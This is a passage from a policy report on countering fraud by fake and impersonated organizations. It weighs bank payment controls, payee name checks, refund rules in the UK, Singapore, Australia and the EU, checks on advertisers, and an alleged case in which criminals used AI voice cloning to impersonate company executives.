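| TRUSTe's seal in the 2000s | Weak; the certifier needed applicants' fees | No | Weak; anyone could copy the logo | Almost none |
| Extended validation certificate | Fairly strong, though applicants pay | Partly | Strong; the browser checks the domain | The certificate's price, if the issuer revokes it |
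| Companies House since November 2025 | Strong | Directors and main owners | None | Small fines; more for fraud, if police can reach the director |
| Solicitors' and financial registers | Strong | Yes | Only if the customer uses the listed contact details | High for members, low for impostors abroad |

A regulator can be independent even if the people and firms it regulates fund it. Solicitors and financial firms also pay fees to their regulators, but they can't lawfully do the same work without the regulator's approval, so a strict regulator doesn't lose their money. A website that disliked TRUSTe's standards could do without the seal, and TRUSTe would get no fee.

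The value of the other features depends on the type of fake. Identity checks and penalties for lying can work against an invented organization, which has to get its own entry, but not against a clone, which never makes one. The sellers on Fiverr got past a register that is independent and lists only qualified people, because nothing connected the entry to the account.

A website could make that connection by emailing a code to the address the regulator holds for a solicitor and asking the seller to enter it. A genuine solicitor could do this in about a minute, but an impostor would first have to break into the solicitor's email, which is the kind of difference in effort that Spence's condition requires.

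## Evidence on payment controls, platform checks and liability

The people behind a fake organization still have to collect the money, however convincing the organization looks. The banks, advertising platforms and web hosts they use can stop some frauds even when the victim believes the website.

### The banks behind spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of a dishonest online business that is hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion links from three months of spam emails in 2010 and followed them to sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. Then they placed more than 100 orders and traced the payments.

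Only 13 banks took the 76 payments the researchers could trace. Three of them served the sellers of more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. Wirecard, whose auditor later accepted forged bank confirmations, was one of the less important banks.

Sellers also shared other suppliers. One registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the web domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar, and basic hosting from a company that ignored complaints started at $30 a month. Opening a new merchant account, which a business needs to take card payments, required days or weeks of checks. The researchers found no provider that would open one in less than five days, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers.

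Losing an account also meant losing money. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that payment providers commonly withheld 10 percent of a risky seller's takings for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller taking $200,000 a month would have $120,000 tied up after six months, and could lose all of it if someone complained that the business was criminal.

Card payments even gave criminals a reason to deliver. A customer who receives nothing can ask the bank to reverse the payment, and a seller with too many reversals can lose its card-processing account. Most of the counterfeit pills that Levchenko and colleagues ordered arrived in the post. A criminal paid by bank transfer has no such reason to send anything.

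### When the card networks cut sellers off

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for risky online sellers, and brand owners began to complain about individual merchant accounts. A brand owner would buy something from a suspect site to find out which bank took the payment, then send the evidence to the card network. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that the bank could contest the complaint. If it didn't, it had to stop the sales or face escalating fines.

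McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission, for two years. A focused campaign severely reduced card sales of counterfeit software. Microsoft began complaining in November 2011, and slides by Savage (2013), one of the researchers, reproduce the sellers' messages. On 20 November one programme told its advertisers that its accounts "were suddenly frozen", and two days later another closed while it looked for a new bank.

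The effect on medicines was weaker, and McCoy and colleagues describe the complaints in that market as less carefully executed. Some programmes closed, while others turned to riskier ways of taking payment and completed fewer sales. Nobody assigned the complaints at random, so this was not a clean experiment. But the sellers blamed their banks in the same month that Microsoft acted, which is good evidence that the complaints worked.

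Sellers then learned to recognize investigators. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that tried to block test purchases while letting real customers through, and that shared blacklists of suspected testers. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) had warned that closing three banks would not end spam, partly because much spam did not sell anything directly.

This evidence applies best to fake shops that take cards. Two card networks served nearly all of the spammers' customers, so a complaint to either could cut off a large share of sales. Investment fraudsters can ask for bank transfers or cryptocurrency instead, and no single network controls those.

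### The $129 million case

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) alleges that they used what it calls "super intelligence" to defraud companies around the world. Police had arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain, and requests to extradite them were pending. No court has yet tested the charges.

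According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment covers July 2024 to February 2026. The men and their accomplices allegedly posed as the company's chief executive and asked employees for help with a confidential transaction. They allegedly used AI to copy the executive's voice or image on calls. They then allegedly referred the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, whom they also impersonated, for instructions on the transfer.

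Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds that Soall allegedly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call". The script included lines to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. The money went to accounts in nine countries, and the conspirators allegedly converted it into cryptocurrency.

The table shows where ordinary controls could have interrupted the alleged scheme.

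| Alleged step | Control that could act there |
|---|---|
| A supposed chief executive asks for help with a secret deal | The employee rings the executive on the number in the company's own directory |
| The employee contacts a supposed lawyer | The employee rings the law firm's switchboard, using a number the caller did not supply |
| The lawyer gives instructions for a transfer | A second person, who has not spoken to the caller or the lawyer, must approve it |
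| The bank sends the money | The bank holds a first large payment to an unfamiliar account |
| The conspirators buy cryptocurrency | None of the above; the company can only try to recover the money |

An employee who doubted the executive could check with the fake lawyer, who would confirm the story. A call-back works only if the employee finds the number independently, just as a saver has to find a broker's number in the regulator's register.

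In one reported case, a second check prevented a fraudulent payment. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes how an employee of a New York investment firm received a message from a fake chief executive in October 2024, then instructions to contact a fake lawyer. The employee had already authorized a transfer of $2.85 million when the firm's operations department stopped it. Edelson doesn't explain what made the department suspicious, but it could question the payment without having to recognize a cloned voice.

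The indictment lists losses for six companies, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company, with an average of about $5.3 million. At that average, $129 million in losses would mean about 24 victims. CBS News reports that the men allegedly targeted thousands of companies, so perhaps one in a hundred paid, or fewer. The six may be among the largest losses, which would mean there were more victims. Nobody has reported how many of the companies that didn't pay had a second approver and how many ignored the message.

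Requiring a second approval costs little compared with losses of this size. If a company makes 2,000 large payments a year and each approval takes $10 worth of someone's time, the rule costs $20,000 a year. It would pay for itself by preventing one $5.3 million loss every 265 years.

### Payee name checks

Until 2020 British banks ignored the name on a transfer. A customer could type "HM Revenue and Customs" above a fraudster's account number, and the money would go to the fraudster. That year the largest banks introduced Confirmation of Payee. The customer's bank now sends the name and account number to the recipient's bank, which replies that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match the one on the account. The customer then decides whether to pay.

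The check is suited to catching frauds in which criminals pose as someone the victim already intends to pay, such as invoice fraud, where they copy a builder's bill and change the account number. Earlier editions of UK Finance's fraud report include losses from before and after the launch.

| | 2019 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud and similar | £114m | £57m | −50% |
| Investment fraud | £95m | £172m | +81% |
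| All authorised push payment fraud | £456m | £583m | +28% |

Losses fell by half where the check should help most, but they nearly doubled where it should help least. This fits the theory, although the pandemic also changed how often firms sent invoices and how much time people spent online. The check may also have led some fraudsters to switch to other kinds of fraud, so the fall in invoice fraud may overstate its benefit.

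An invented investment firm can incorporate, open an account in its own name and pass the name check. The customer's banking app then confirms that the money is going to the company he typed in. The match is genuine but, like the West Middlesex's account at the Bank of England, it proves very little about whether the firm is legitimate. A clone firm has more trouble passing the check, because its account is unlikely to be in the real firm's name. It can still register a company with a similar name, or tell the victim that the money goes through a "client account" under a different name.

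The check might not have helped in the New York case either. If a fake lawyer supplied both the account number and the account holder's name, the two would match. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025, but only for transfers in euros.

### Who bears the loss

Until recently, someone who authorized a transfer to a fraudster usually had no legal right to a refund. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so a bank now loses money if it lets fraudsters open accounts. Banks may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, though neither exception applies to customers whose circumstances made them vulnerable to the fraud. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities, but it would not cover the British company in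 the New York case.

Other governments have divided the losses differently.

| Rule | Who bears the loss | Payments to a fake investment firm |
|---|---|---|
| UK, since October 2024 | The two banks, half each | Covered if the money goes to another person's account in the UK |
| Singapore, since December 2024 | The bank or telecoms company if it neglected a listed duty, otherwise the customer | Not covered if the customer authorized them |
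| Australia, act of February 2025 | A bank, telecoms company or platform that breaks its duties | Covered only if a firm broke a duty |
| EU, political agreement of November 2025 | The bank, if a fraudster posed as that bank or it lacked proper fraud controls | Covered only if the bank's controls were inadequate |

Singapore's rule covers phishing, in which criminals use a fake website to steal a customer's login and make the payment themselves. A separate law, which took effect in July 2025, covers victims who insist on paying. It goes further than any other rule here to protect people from their own decisions, by letting the police restrict a person's bank account for 30 days at a time if they believe that person is about to send money to a fraudster.

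Australia's act sets fines of up to about A$50 million for firms that fail to prevent, detect or report scams, but its duties apply to an industry only after the government brings that industry under the act. Under the EU's reform, a bank that refunded a victim could recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. The reform applies only after a transition period.

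Britain has the clearest results so far. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims recovered 88 percent of eligible losses in the first nine months of mandatory reimbursement. In 2023, under a voluntary code that not every bank had joined, they recovered 67 percent of all push payment losses. The two figures cover somewhat different payments, but the share recovered clearly rose. Because refunds come after a fraud, a high refund rate doesn't show that there was less fraud.

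### Whether refunds make customers careless

Banks objected that customers would take less care if someone else paid for their mistakes. Fearon's formula shows why they might. In the earlier example, a £20 check caught four in five mimics. For a customer with £2,000 at stake, the check was worthwhile if more than 1.25 percent of honest-looking parties were mimics. If a refund leaves only £100 at stake, it is worthwhile only if more than 25 percent are.

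The rest of the loss moves to the banks, which can check payments more cheaply than customers can. Each bank would pay £950 towards that refund. If software costs 10p per payment checked and catches half of all frauds, it saves a bank money when more than about one payment in 4,750 is fraudulent. Refunds can therefore reduce fraud even if they make customers less careful, as long as the banks' extra checks catch more fraud than the customers' checks used to.

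Loss figures don't settle whether compulsory refunds make customers careless. British push payment losses rose in 2025, the first full year of compulsory refunds, as the banks' objection predicts. But losses reported to the FBI rose even faster, and American banks have no duty to refund victims. Within Britain, losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell while losses to investment fraud rose. Victims of both could claim refunds, so general carelessness can't explain the difference.

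The bank TSB promised much earlier, in April 2019, to refund innocent victims of fraud. It has since said that its customers did not become less careful, but it also used the promise in its marketing, which gave it a reason to make that claim.

Customers may also not know about the refund or doubt that they would get it. If they expect to spend weeks arguing with a bank, they still have reason to be careful, and they aren't thinking about refunds if they believe a broker is genuine.

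Fraudsters have more obvious reasons to adapt. The British rule doesn't cover payments to foreign accounts, which may partly explain why fraudulent payments abroad recently doubled. It also doesn't cover a customer who moves money to a cryptocurrency account in her own name and sends it to the fraudster from there. Banks and regulators should therefore watch the uncovered routes as closely as the covered ones.

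Losses can also fall without compulsory refunds. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter from 2023 to 2024, before the country's act passed. The government had opened a national anti-scam centre in mid-2023, and banks had added their own controls.

### Checking advertisers

Large investment frauds spend heavily on advertising, and the platforms that sell it can check who is buying. A check that stops a fraudulent advertisement protects everyone who would have seen it. Since 2021 Google has required most financial advertisers in Britain to show that the Financial Conduct Authority has authorised them.

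After Taiwan made platforms verify who was paying for advertisements, scam advertisements there fell by roughly 90%, according to internal Meta documents reported by Reuters in December 2025. The documents also indicated that some of these advertisements were shown to users in other countries instead. A check in one country may therefore look more effective than it would be worldwide.

Platforms lose revenue when they turn advertisers away. In earlier internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Under a rule described in the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95 percent or higher, so an advertiser rated 90 percent likely to be a fraudster could keep buying advertisements. The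 EU's plan to make platforms repay banks would give Meta a financial reason to lower that threshold.

Fraudsters can get around identity checks on advertisers, as they can with checks on company directors, by paying a real person to pass them. They can also take over the account of an honest advertiser who has already passed.

### How fast fake sites come down

How quickly a criminal website comes down depends on whether anyone has a reason to request its removal. In 2008 Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared how long different kinds of criminal websites survived. Phishing pages on hacked computers lasted about two days on average, sites for fake escrow companies about nine days, and sites for fake employers that recruited people to launder money about 13 days.

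Banks paid specialists to remove copies of their own websites. The fake employers helped criminals rob many banks but didn't use any bank's name, so no bank treated them as its own problem. These figures support Eric Lawrence's point about invented companies, but they are old, and hosting companies may respond faster now.

Even a fast takedown may come too late to make a cheap fake site unprofitable. At five orders a day, the fake shop in the made-up accounts would take 72 days to earn back the cost of a £6,000 front, but only two days to earn back £100. A takedown on day 13 would therefore leave only the owner of the £6,000 front with a loss.

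### American rules on impersonation and fake reviews

Two rules let the FTC seek fines for forged cues. One, in force since April 2024, bans posing as a government body or a business. The other, in force since October 2024, bans buying, selling or writing fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-written ones. Fines under either rule can exceed $50,000 per violation.

Enforcement has been modest compared with the billions of dollars Americans report losing to impostors. In the impersonation rule's first year, the FTC brought five cases under it and had 13 websites shut down for impersonating the agency. In December 2025, 14 months after the review rule took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies.

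The impersonation rule covers pretending to be someone else, so it suits clones of real organizations much better than invented ones. The review rule does apply to an invented company's testimonials, but the FTC would have to find the owner and collect the fine. Both rules probably work best on real businesses with an address and something to lose. A lamp shop that exists only as a website run from abroad can ignore a letter from the FTC.

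### Protecting the decision to pay

Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, argues that defenders have focused on detecting deepfakes when they should be protecting decisions. A review he cites found that people detect deepfakes only about 55.5 percent of the time, so he concludes that training them to spot fakes won't protect them. He recommends that organizations require a pause and a check through a separate channel before anyone can complete a large payment.

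His main idea is "decision compression", in which fraudsters leave a victim less time to check by saying the deal is urgent and secret and by keeping the victim busy on calls. In a 2024 case in Hong Kong, an employee sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video meeting in which the other participants were deepfakes. Interrupting the meeting to check who they were would have seemed rude.

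Ashraf recommends a protocol he developed, called Calm, Check, Confirm, but offers little evidence that it works. He sets out hypotheses for others to test and applies his coding scheme only to the Hong Kong case. His graph shows less time for checking as fraudsters switch between email, video and messaging, and places this case at 30 minutes. His table records only that the payment happened on the same day, so the graph illustrates his prediction and should not count as data.

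Other cases still support the argument. The New York investment firm's operations department stopped a payment after the employee had believed the impostors. Card networks cut off sellers of counterfeit software without teaching customers to recognize it. These controls would have worked just as well against a perfect forgery as against a clumsy one, which is their main advantage as forgeries improve.

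How well they work depends on the type of fake.

| Type of fraud | Call-back | Second approval | Payee name check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonated executive | Reaches the real executive | Works if the approver is independent | Little use if the fraudster supplies the payee's name |
| Clone firm | Reaches the real firm, through the register | Helps if the second person checks the register | Often shows a mismatch |
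| Invented firm with its own account | Reaches the fraudsters | Helps only if the second person is more sceptical | Shows a match |
| Fake shop paid by card | Reaches the fraudsters, if anyone | Nobody would bother | Does not apply |

Protecting the decision works best when a real party exists who can deny the story. If the firm is invented, there is nobody to call, so someone still has to judge whether the organization is real. A delay may help by giving a relative or bank employee time to ask questions, but a saver who has talked to a fake adviser for months may wait and then pay anyway.

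Ashraf predicts that fraudsters will increasingly intercept call-backs, for example by answering with a cloned voice. The false lawyers in the New York case came close to this by waiting for the employee to contact them. Calling an independently found number defeats this trick unless the criminals have also taken over the phone line or changed the directory.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* advises staff to treat urgency and secrecy as warning signs and to ask whether their organization normally does things this way. Following this advice takes no skill at spotting fakes. An employee who handles payments every week can judge what is normal more easily than a saver choosing a broker for the first time. The advice also depends on how managers behave, because a fake request will sound normal if the real chief executive often demands secret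 payments at short notice.

### Delays and honest new firms

Every control also stops some legitimate payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate. If a legitimate payment is held, a family may lose the house they were buying, or a builder may be unable to buy materials.

Suppose one in every 1,000 first payments to a new recipient is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 80 percent of the frauds and 2 percent of the honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, the bank holds 80 frauds and 1,998 honest payments, or about 25 honest ones for each fraud. If the average fraud is £2,000 and the bank stops all 80, customers save £160,000. The delays are worthwhile if each one costs an honest customer less than about £80. They would usually be worthwhile for a £20,000 investment but rarely for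 a £30 order.

Name checks produce false alarms too. A café may trade as The Copper Kettle while its account belongs to J. Patel Catering Ltd, so a customer who enters the café's name gets a warning. After enough false alarms, customers may start to ignore all warnings, including those about actual fraud.

New firms bear more than their share of these costs. McCoy and colleagues note that businesses with little history of card payments, including honest start-ups, may have to go through an intermediary. They add that intermediaries serving risky sellers might charge 10 percent or more, when an ordinary shop paid under 2 percent. If a provider also held back a tenth of the takings for six months, it would owe a start-up with £10,000 of monthly sales £6,000 by the end. Unlike an established firm, which can wait for the money, a new one may need it for rent.
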